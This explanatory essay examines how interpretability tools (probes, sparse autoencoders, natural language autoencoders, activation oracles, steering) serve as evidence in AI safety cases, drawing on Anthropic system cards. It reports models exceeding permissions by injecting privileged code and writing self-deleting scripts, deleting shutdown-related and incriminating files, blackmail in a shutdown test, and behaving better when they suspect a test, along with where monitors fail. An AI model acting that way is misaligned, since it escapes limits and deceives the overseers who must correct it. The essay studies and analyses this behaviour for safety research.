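# Interpretability Evidence in AI Safety Cases and the Risk of Acting on a Misread Result

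## Safety cases, alignment assessments and the internal features of a model

Companies that build large AI models publish evidence that a new model is safe enough to use, and some of that evidence now comes from the numbers the model computes as it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a programming session in which an early version of the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to edit. After a long search, the model found a way to inject code into a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's features in that session, which are internal patterns that researchers take to stand for concepts. A feature they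 had labelled as concealed or deceptive action was active while the model wrote the line that set off the exploit, and another, labelled "strategic manipulation", was active during the clean-up.

Suppose somebody at the company has to decide the next morning whether staff may go on using this model. Much of that decision needs no internal evidence, because the transcript already shows the model getting around a permission. The transcript doesn't settle why the model cleaned up afterwards. Anthropic concedes that the comment is "technically a plausible justification", and human programmers remove temporary changes for the same reason. If the model was tidying, it is careless about permissions, and tighter permissions would fix much of the problem. The situation is much worse if it was hiding something, because the company can then no longer take the model's logs and explanations at face value.

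The features make hiding the more likely explanation. Anthropic wrote in its summary of this and similar incidents that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Transformer's news article on the system card, went a little further, saying the inner workings suggested that the model knew it was breaking the rules, did so anyway and "proceeded to lie about it".

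A high number supports that conclusion only if the label fits the pattern and the pattern concerns the model's own conduct, not merely the subject of the text in front of it. Even then, the model may represent an action as concealment without thinking it wrong. Anthropic made this distinction about a different session, judging that the features tracked a model circumventing a check "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". The company also ran these analyses on early versions of the model, so the final version would still need to be examined even if they were read correctly.

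### Activations and features

A language model splits text into small pieces, mostly words or parts of words, and passes each piece through a stack of processing layers. At every layer, it computes an activation for that piece, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, without engineers assigning them meanings, and a researcher can usually learn very little from one number alone.

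Combinations of the numbers in an activation are more informative than the individual numbers. Some fixed combinations rise when the text is about a particular thing, such as a security hole or an apology. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers call such a combination a direction in that space. A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent a concept, and it is active when the activation extends far in that direction.

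Researchers find the direction first, then name it based on the passages that make it most active and the words it makes the model more likely to write. A label such as "concealment" is therefore a summary of examples. A feature with that label may be active because the model is concealing something, or because it is reading a story about a burglar. To account for this when screening transcripts from training, Anthropic discarded groups of cases in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.

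A feature reading is a statement, based on a model's activations, about what the model represents, believes or intends. Examples are "the model was hiding its tracks" and "the model had no thought of hiding anything". A developer over-claims a reading by stating it more strongly than the tests support.

### Why developers look inside

Developers also read what a model writes and watch what it does, which is simpler than examining its internal features. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor it for signs of trouble. But the chain of thought can be incomplete. In the opening example, the model wrote the innocent explanation, and a reviewer who had only that text would have had trouble objecting to it. Anthropic also admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered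 oversights that had put it at risk of overestimating the reliability of monitoring written reasoning.

Behavioural tests can mislead because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so. This does not show that the models notice tests unprompted and act differently as a result, but the institute could not rule that out. Two recent Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests, but the institute declined to conclude that they never would, partly because they might have recognised the tests.

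Anthropic uses the term verbalised awareness for cases where a model mentions the test in its answer or reasoning. It uses unverbalised awareness for cases where only the internals suggest that the model takes the situation for a test, which reading transcripts cannot reveal. A developer that wants to know whether good behaviour in testing will carry over to real use therefore ends up examining the activations as well. Feature readings then serve both as evidence in their own right and as support for the behavioural tests, so a mistaken reading of evaluation awareness can undermine conclusions from tests that did not examine the model's internals.

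### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model does not hide its actions from its overseers". Evidence is a fact that a reader can trust. For this claim, it might be that the concealment features stayed inactive through ten thousand working sessions. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to be roughly that at least one of these features becomes active whenever the model hides an action, and that the ten thousand sessions resemble the ones in which people will use the model.

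Anybody with access can check the count of sessions, but the rule is much harder to establish, and writers of safety cases are tempted to skip it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published framework for AI that bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on the evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the method was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and aerospace, rail and car engineers use it too. In the classical version, as Lee and colleagues describe it, engineers design a system to a precise specification, systematically list the ways its parts can fail, and show that they have dealt with each. This works because the same inputs give the same outputs and people understand how the components behave. Neither condition holds for a large language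 model. Its developer trains it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and finds out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues conclude that arguments that depend on understanding the components cannot fully apply.

Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) has an obvious appeal in that tradition because it is the closest thing AI developers have to opening the casing and inspecting the parts, although the inspection may not be good enough.

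Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems grew quickly in 2024, when the British institute made them a research programme, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field, think that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model in which the developer has found nothing wrong. This criticism applies with some force to feature readings made on a finished model, where the developer looks for problems and reports finding none. It applies less to monitoring features during training, which Anthropic did for Mythos Preview and which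 led it to correct some training problems along the way.

### System cards, alignment assessments and risk reports

Anthropic's main safety documents have names other than "safety case". A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and the reasons for release. The one for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to political bias. An alignment assessment is the developer's investigation of whether the model behaves as intended, and it usually appears as a chapter of the system card. For Mythos Preview, it drew on scripted tests, automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, a review of training data, reports from staff who had used the model, outside testers, and the study of the model's internals, including feature readings.

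In a risk report, a developer draws on its system cards and other evidence to argue how large the danger from its models is. Anthropic says that a risk report covers all its models at the time of publication, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes the overall risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the Mythos Preview card, is a smaller document of the same kind. The company estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. The alignment assessment informs the first estimate. In discussing its earlier models, Anthropic also wrote that it took further reassurance from the "limited amount" of work it had done on the internals of recent ones. The company therefore uses the same family of methods as evidence against a model in the system card and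 as a source of reassurance in the risk update.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided calling *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a safety case, because the term might imply that the developer had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance. They wanted only to estimate the existing risk, which doesn't require meeting a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case. It sets out a core argument on misalignment in eight numbered claims with sub-claims. One sub-claim is that, given the alignment assessment, undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. A feature reading can therefore inform the assessment, then a numbered claim, and then a one-word rating of overall risk. Caveats may be lost each time someone condenses it.

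Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework under which the company writes these reports, recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It also commits the company to alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate interpretability. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The company that interprets a model's features is usually also the one that wants to use the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

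### The decisions that depend on them

The earliest decision is whether to allow internal use. Before giving staff the first version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept it out of internal programming tools for 24 hours while its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. The model passed, and staff could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic has since acknowledged that when it first deployed these early versions internally, it was not aware of the level of risk they posed.

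Developers also decide how much protection to put around a model, including which permissions to give it, how closely to monitor it and what to tell customers. Anthropic urged the outside partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it in settings where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. Feature readings probably have the most practical effect on these choices, because protections can be adjusted by degrees and a worrying but uncertain finding can justify an extra check even if it doesn't settle any larger question.

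It is easy to overstate how much features have contributed to release decisions, which are the decisions outsiders notice. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at hacking, not because of the concealment findings, and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, which are behavioural evidence. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

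In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case until they decommission the system, so evidence that turns out to be wrong reopens the question of whether the system may stay in service. A system card describes a model at its release. Unless the developer revisits the card, an interpretability result that later proves wrong may remain as evidence for the safety of a model that thousands of people already use.

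### False reassurance and false alarm

An interpretability reading can mislead decision-makers in two ways. False reassurance occurs when a developer concludes that a model is safe without sufficient evidence. For example, the concealment features stay inactive, so the developer concludes that the model conceals nothing and gives it wider access. A false alarm occurs when a developer concludes that a model is misbehaving without sufficient evidence. For example, the features are active, so the developer concludes that the model is deceiving its users and shelves or retrains it, when the model was only tidying up a file. In both cases the evidence is inadequate, but the conclusion may still be true. A developer that uses a worthless test to clear a harmless model is right by luck, and will presumably use the same test on the next model.

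False reassurance can put a dangerous model into wide use, whereas a false alarm wastes money and delays useful work. If false alarms happen often enough, staff also stop taking alarms seriously. False reassurance is less likely to be corrected, because people check the transcript after an alarm and may find the innocent explanation, but they have no reason to look again after an all-clear.

A false alarm can lead a developer to miss a real fault, so erring on the side of alarm is not always safe. Suppose that the clean-up in the opening example really was tidying, but the developer took it for deception. The developer might then train the model against deception, find that the concealment features had become less active, and record an improvement. The model would still have its actual fault, the habit of forcing a way past permissions, even though the developer now had a reassuring measurement.

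## How an activation becomes a statement about what a model is thinking

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell just by looking at them whether a model is concealing something. Researchers need a tool that turns the activation into a score, a word or a paragraph of English. The simplest tools do a little arithmetic on the activation and leave the interpretation to people. The most convenient tools are language models, which write fluent descriptions even when they are wrong. In the formulas below, x is the activation at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word).

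### Probes

To build a probe for lying, researchers might collect 500 replies in which a model lies and 500 in which it is honest, run them through the model and save the activations. They then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, without changing the model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 trained a separate classifier on each layer of a network.

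A probe takes in an activation and puts out one number:

s = w · x + b

The list w holds one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and a constant, b, to get the score s. The score is high when the activation extends far in the direction w, so a probe is in effect a feature that researchers build for a concept they choose.

Someone must then choose a threshold, and the probe flags every reply that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of lies that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. If 100 replies out of 100,000 are lies, it will flag 90 of them along with 999 honest replies, so only about one flag in twelve will be right.

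These rates hold only for text like the examples. Training finds whatever separates the two groups, so if all the lies came from role play, w may be a direction for role play rather than lying. The probe would still do very well on other examples from the same collection. A developer therefore needs test examples from a different source, preferably from the sort of work the model will do.

### Sparse autoencoders

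A probe can find only what its builders thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train a small network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list, f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the table W_enc works like a probe with its own weights, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the list to build an approximation of the original activation:

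x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the scores in f. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total of the scores. The penalty makes the list sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time.

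The approximation is never perfect, and the part it leaves out may matter. If the SAE has learned no feature for a concept, that concept cannot appear as an active feature, however strongly the model represents it. An inactive "concealment" feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because the activation may contain information about concealment that the SAE missed.

After training, a feature has a number but no name. There are usually too many features for people to name from their top passages and favoured words, so another language model often writes the labels. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives two labels for feature 8,221 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's small model Gemma 2. The dictionary comes from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "mentions of the word 'template'" using one method and "template"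 using another.

The first label describes wording, while the second could describe an idea. The difference hardly matters for templates, but a safety team would draw different conclusions from "mentions of hiding things" and "concealment". The sample behind that Neuronpedia page contains about three million tokens, and the top-ranked passages are its extremes. A reader can infer little about what a mid-range score means from a label based on those passages.

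Researchers can check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the stage where the work is slowest and becomes less reliable.

A standard SAE also produces far too much output to read. It handles one token at a time, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June reports that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Somebody has to choose which ones to report. Anthropic tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet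 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the averaged features, against 95% with the ordinary ones, which often contain specific phrases from the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no separate labelling step. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

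The verbalizer's prompt asks for an account of a vector (a list of numbers) and contains a placeholder. Researchers put the activation, suitably rescaled, where the model would normally look up the numbers for that placeholder, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor runs the snippets through its early layers, up to the layer the activation came from, and a last learned step converts the result into x̂. Training minimises the average of

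‖x − x̂‖²

over a large collection of activations. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor came closest. Researchers first scale all activations to the same length, so *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) can write the reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

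This procedure doesn't reward true descriptions, because nobody has a list of them to compare with. The verbalizer earns its reward when the reconstructor's output points in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable either. They keep it readable with a penalty and with the way they start the training. Before the main stage, they train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This is partly why an NLA description sounds like a report of somebody's thoughts. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

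A false statement can earn reward if it helps the reconstructor. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a royal chronicle that the text never mentions. Passages about Korean records and passages about that chronicle presumably produce similar activations, so the invented detail may still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting statements from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false statements related to the topic also contributed more than unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to show which statements in a single description were true. They recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to a statement that recurs at neighbouring tokens.

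The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation never made it through the text.

Even a high FVE would not show that the descriptions are good. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models, found that the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took the high figure as a sign that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*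 (2026) reports evidence in the descriptions' favor. The open model Qwen3-8B had to infer hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of somebody writing in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions evidently let the model use information that it had not managed to report from the text.

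NLAs are slow because they generate about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator studying a long programming session therefore has to decide in advance which passages to look at.

### Activation oracles and the template lens

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question as input and answers in English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to make a user guess the word "tree" without ever writing it. When given that model's activations, the oracle named both the goal and the secret word.

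*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the standard training material as questions and answers about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice in predicting the text before or after an activation. Oracle training therefore rewards right answers, unlike NLA training. But researchers can supply only answers they already know, for instance because they gave the model a hidden instruction. Anyone who asks whether a new model is deceiving its developer is relying on the oracle to generalise from easier questions.

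Oracles and NLAs share a weakness called text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the surrounding text, so a tool may recover that text and base its answer on it. The answer might then be correct but reveal nothing about the model's internal state beyond what is in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a way to rule this out in one setting. It applied the same verbalizer to three versions of a model, each with a different secret word to hint at, while they processed the same user message. The verbalizer gave three different answers, and the text could not have caused the difference.

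The question can also steer an oracle's answer. For example, asking "Is the model concealing something?" suggests concealment to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of questions moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. They think invented answers are harder to spot in oracle responses than in NLA descriptions, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

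The template lens (T-lens) produces only scores for single words, so it cannot make up a story. Anthropic describes it as measuring how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. For example, "perhaps" gets a high score if the activation resembles those that usually precede that word. The score does not indicate who is uncertain, or about what. When the T-lens and an NLA indicate similar concepts, Anthropic considers this meaningful evidence that the activation encoded them, though it still finds both tools hard to interpret with confidence.

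### Changing an activation to see what happens

All these tools read an activation and leave it as it was. Steering changes it while the model is running. To strengthen a feature with direction v, researchers replace x with

x' = x + αv

where α sets the size of the push and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the feature, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along v. If v has length one, the formula is

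x' = x − (x · v)v

The model then continues its computation from the altered activation. If its behaviour changes as the label predicts, the feature probably influenced that behaviour.

This conclusion is only probable because a large enough change in any direction disturbs a model. Suppose a model stops writing self-deleting scripts after researchers remove its concealment feature. The removal may have reduced its tendency to conceal things, or it may just have made the model worse at writing scripts. To tell these apart, researchers repeat the experiment with a change of the same size in a random direction, and count only the difference between the two results. This is a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. Changing unrelated features that are active in the same passage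 is a stricter control, since this also interferes with something the model is computing.

In an experiment of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of one token in that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. The difference between these activations was v. Adding v at that token alone produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

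In an earlier experiment with a rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, and the model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time. That edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" does not directly make any odd number more likely, so the result is better evidence that the model was using what the description identified. The setting is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the even-number behaviour through the public version of the model.

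### From an active feature to an intention

A developer that finds a "concealment" feature active on a line of code could make any of four claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. The feature is active on this line.
2. The feature tracks concealment across different contexts.
3. The model uses the feature in producing the line.
4. The model believes or intends what the label says, in this case that it is hiding something.

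The label "concealment" makes it easy to jump from the top of this list to the bottom, because the word already implies an intention. A feature labeled "self-deleting code" could have the same scores, and few people would read a motive into it.

Imagine a model that is working on a programming job and writes a script that deletes itself after running. An SAE feature labelled "concealment" has a score of 8 on the line that does the deleting. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

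To show that the feature is active, the team needs the score and something to compare it with. A score of 8 is unusually high if the feature goes above 3 on only one token in ten thousand of ordinary code, but not if half of all shell scripts reach 8. The team should also confirm that it used an SAE that works on this version of the model, and list the other features active on the same line. There might be seventy, including "temporary files" and "end of task", so a report that mentions only "concealment" would be accurate but misleading.

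Testing whether the feature tracks concealment requires many passages. The label may be based on only twenty, mostly from crime fiction and articles about malware, with no scripts. So the team collects 100 scripts in which a programmer deletes something to hide it from reviewers, and 100 that use the same commands to delete temporary files. If the feature passes the threshold on 92 of the dishonest scripts and 70 of the innocent ones, it mostly responds to deletion, and the label is wrong for code. If it passed on only 4 of the innocent scripts, the results would support the label. The team would still need to test scripts that the model is only reading, because a feature that is just as active on a stranger's malware tracks concealment as a topic rather than the model's own concealment.

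A feature can pass all these tests without affecting what the model writes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens, a method that sends an activation straight through a model's final output step to see which word scores highest. A high score shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires further evidence.

Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked alike but affected a model's answers differently. Both were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. They responded most strongly to similar passages and promoted similar words, all related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned green as a numerical colour code. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature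 changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the top passages. Adding the favoured words and each feature's connections to later features improved this to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but it suggests that the passages researchers use to name a feature are a poor guide to what the feature does. The same problem came up in a test where a model could blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail when Anthropic strengthened it. The others were connected to features about merely discussing desperation.

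For the self-deleting script, the team would run the model 100 times from a point just before the deletion line. Suppose it writes the deletion in 80 runs, but in only 25 with the concealment feature removed, compared with 78 when a random direction is removed and 74 when an unrelated feature is removed. That would be good evidence that the model uses the concealment feature to write the deletion. The team should then remove the same feature on tasks where deletion is plainly innocent. If the model stops deleting there too, the feature drives deletion in general, and the team has found a real cause but mislabeled it as concealment.

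Experiments of this kind cannot measure a model's beliefs or intentions directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who studied evaluation awareness, state that a model's true belief is unobservable. They changed things that should make the model more or less likely to think it was in a test, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and checked whether the NLA's reading moved in the expected direction. It generally did. They conclude that the reading rises and falls with the belief, but warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

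The same approach would work for the script. The team could run three versions of the job, telling the model in the first that a reviewer will compare the files afterwards, in the second that nobody will look, and in the third that a separate system records every change, so deleting the script hides nothing. A model that is hiding something has a reason to delete the script mainly in the first version, whereas a tidy model has the same reason in all three. If the deletions and the feature's activity both occur mainly in the first version, it is hard to describe the model's behavior without saying that it is hiding something. If the model deletes the script every time and the feature is equally active every time, "concealment" was too strong a name for what the tests had found. Much of the evidence at this stage comes from the model's behavior, with the feature as support.

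Some people would still object that a pattern of behaviour, however complete, is not an intention. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar question, what it means for a model to hold a belief, when they studied real incidents in 2026, and they sometimes disagreed about such questions. A safety team can often leave them open. Before it widens the model's permissions, it needs to know whether the model will delete evidence when it expects a review. Running the three versions of the job tests that prediction, whether or not the behaviour counts as an intention.

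## What developers have reported from inside their models

Anthropic first put evidence of this kind into a system card in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did so because the model remarked more and more often during training that a scenario looked like a test, and models that remark on this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Setting those transcripts aside and measuring behaviour on the rest would have worked only if the model always mentioned its suspicion.

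### Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the suspicion of a test

The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. For each set of test prompts, they listed the ten features whose average activity had risen most. Several of these concerned fakery. One responded to false or fabricated statements, another to fiction, and a third to machine-generated text, promoting the word "lorem" from the standard placeholder text. Feature activity had hardly changed on ordinary documents. For the honeypots, a set of staged temptations, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about testing could not have caused the rise.

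The lists also contained many features that seemed irrelevant. On the tests about financial crime, the feature that rose most was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", with fake content in third place and colons in a data format in fourth. Anthropic picked out the features that seemed related to testing. This is a sensible way to choose what to study next, but by itself it shows only that some features with suggestive labels became more active.

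The next experiment tested whether the model used them. The researchers assembled fourteen directions: the four most interesting features from the comparison, six more with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and four made by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another (for example, "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario"). They then pushed the model away from each direction at every token while it worked through 100 honeypot prompts. They set the strength of the push by hand, looking for one that changed behaviour without making the answers incoherent.

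Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of cases and usually in 5% or fewer. As a control, the researchers steered the model away from ten randomly chosen SAE features by the same amount. This reduced remarks about testing by less, and the model never misbehaved.

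The control makes it unlikely that any sufficiently hard push corrupts the model. It doesn't exclude another explanation Anthropic raised, that the directions mixed awareness of testing with good behaviour, so suppressing them removed some of both. In one scenario, the model could delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With the "testing" direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic took this as suggestive evidence that the model normally suspected a test without saying so, but conceded that the push might just have damaged the model's reasoning.

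The effect also depended heavily on the test. Suppression produced one or a few bad actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in the financial crime scenarios. Even in the worst case, the final model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which, with nothing suppressed, took bad actions on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. This comparison puts the newer model at a disadvantage, because the older one kept any benefit it got from noticing tests. It is therefore fairly good evidence of real improvement, provided that suppression actually removed the newer model's suspicion that it was being tested.

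Anthropic claimed that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness", which amounts to saying that the model uses these features. The steering experiments support this, but the evidence from undisturbed behaviour is much weaker. The researchers collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the features predicted which ones would be bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features did slightly better than chance. The researchers also looked for features related to deception or secrecy that had grown during training and found none, but they called these experiments "far from airtight".

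Anthropic used tests of dangerous skills, such as helping to make weapons, to choose the level of protection for Sonnet 4.5. The features did not settle whether to release the model, but they contributed to a separate judgment in the alignment assessment that it was "very likely" among the most trustworthy systems yet released.

### Claude Opus 4.6: explaining odd behaviour

In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". An attribution graph shows which features led to which others and, eventually, to the word the model wrote. Unlike the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which were asked questions, Anthropic's produced a free description of 256 tokens for each activation, much like the verbalizer of an NLA.

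In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model was lying. The attribution graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer overrode the tool's when the model reported the result. Anthropic ruled out intentional deception as the cause.

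The deception features became active after the model wrote 491, so they could not have caused it. At that point the oracle's output also described a model "about to complete a deceptive response". From this, Anthropic concluded that the model recognised afterwards that its report was misleading. The evidence for this claim about the model's belief is weaker than the evidence about what caused it to write 491. The mismatch between the report and the tool's output was visible in the transcript, and tracking it would help a model predict text, whoever was responsible for it. If the researchers had relied only on the fact that the deception features were active, they would have raised a false alarm about the model's motive.

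In two other investigations, the researchers could check their reading against something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. Before it answered, a feature for Russia had become active at the word "next", and the oracle was describing a Russian text. The Russian answer confirmed the reading. In the other case, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but then wrote 48, and at one point it wrote that its fingers were possessed. The researchers traced the 48 to a feature for saying "48" that was active from the problem statement onwards. Anthropic knew that training had rewarded the model for that answer because the problem was labelled incorrectly.

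In a more important case, there was nothing comparable to check. During automated audits, Opus 4.6 showed a preference for deleting files about shutting down AI systems, which looks like self-preservation. Anthropic asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to assess the new one from internal reports. Opus 4.5 wrote that interpretability analysis suggested the behaviour "may stem from the model believing such files are 'fake'". Anthropic found the assessment as a whole "largely fair". The wording is cautious, but this interpretation of what the model believed made an alarming behaviour look less alarming, which is false reassurance if the interpretation is wrong.

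### How much suspicion was left in Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6 with better-matched controls, built by the same method as the testing directions but from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Only one of four testing directions had a clear effect in the automated audits. Suppressing it made the model more likely to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, with smaller effects on deception and self-preservation. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in staged scenarios about sabotage, blackmail and framing somebody for a crime. Anthropic described the increases as "modest". Its benign explanation was that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. If so, the suppressed model is less safe than the one customers get.

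The researchers then used the oracle to see how much unstated suspicion the suppression had removed. They sampled 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript, had the oracle describe the activation at each one, and flagged the transcript if any description suggested that the model was reasoning about a test. Without suppression, they flagged a very high share of transcripts. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's explicit remarks about testing, but the share of flagged transcripts remained fairly high.

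Counting a transcript on the strength of one token in 50 makes this measure very sensitive to invented descriptions. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test at a share p of tokens, and its errors are independent, the share of innocent transcripts that it flags is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

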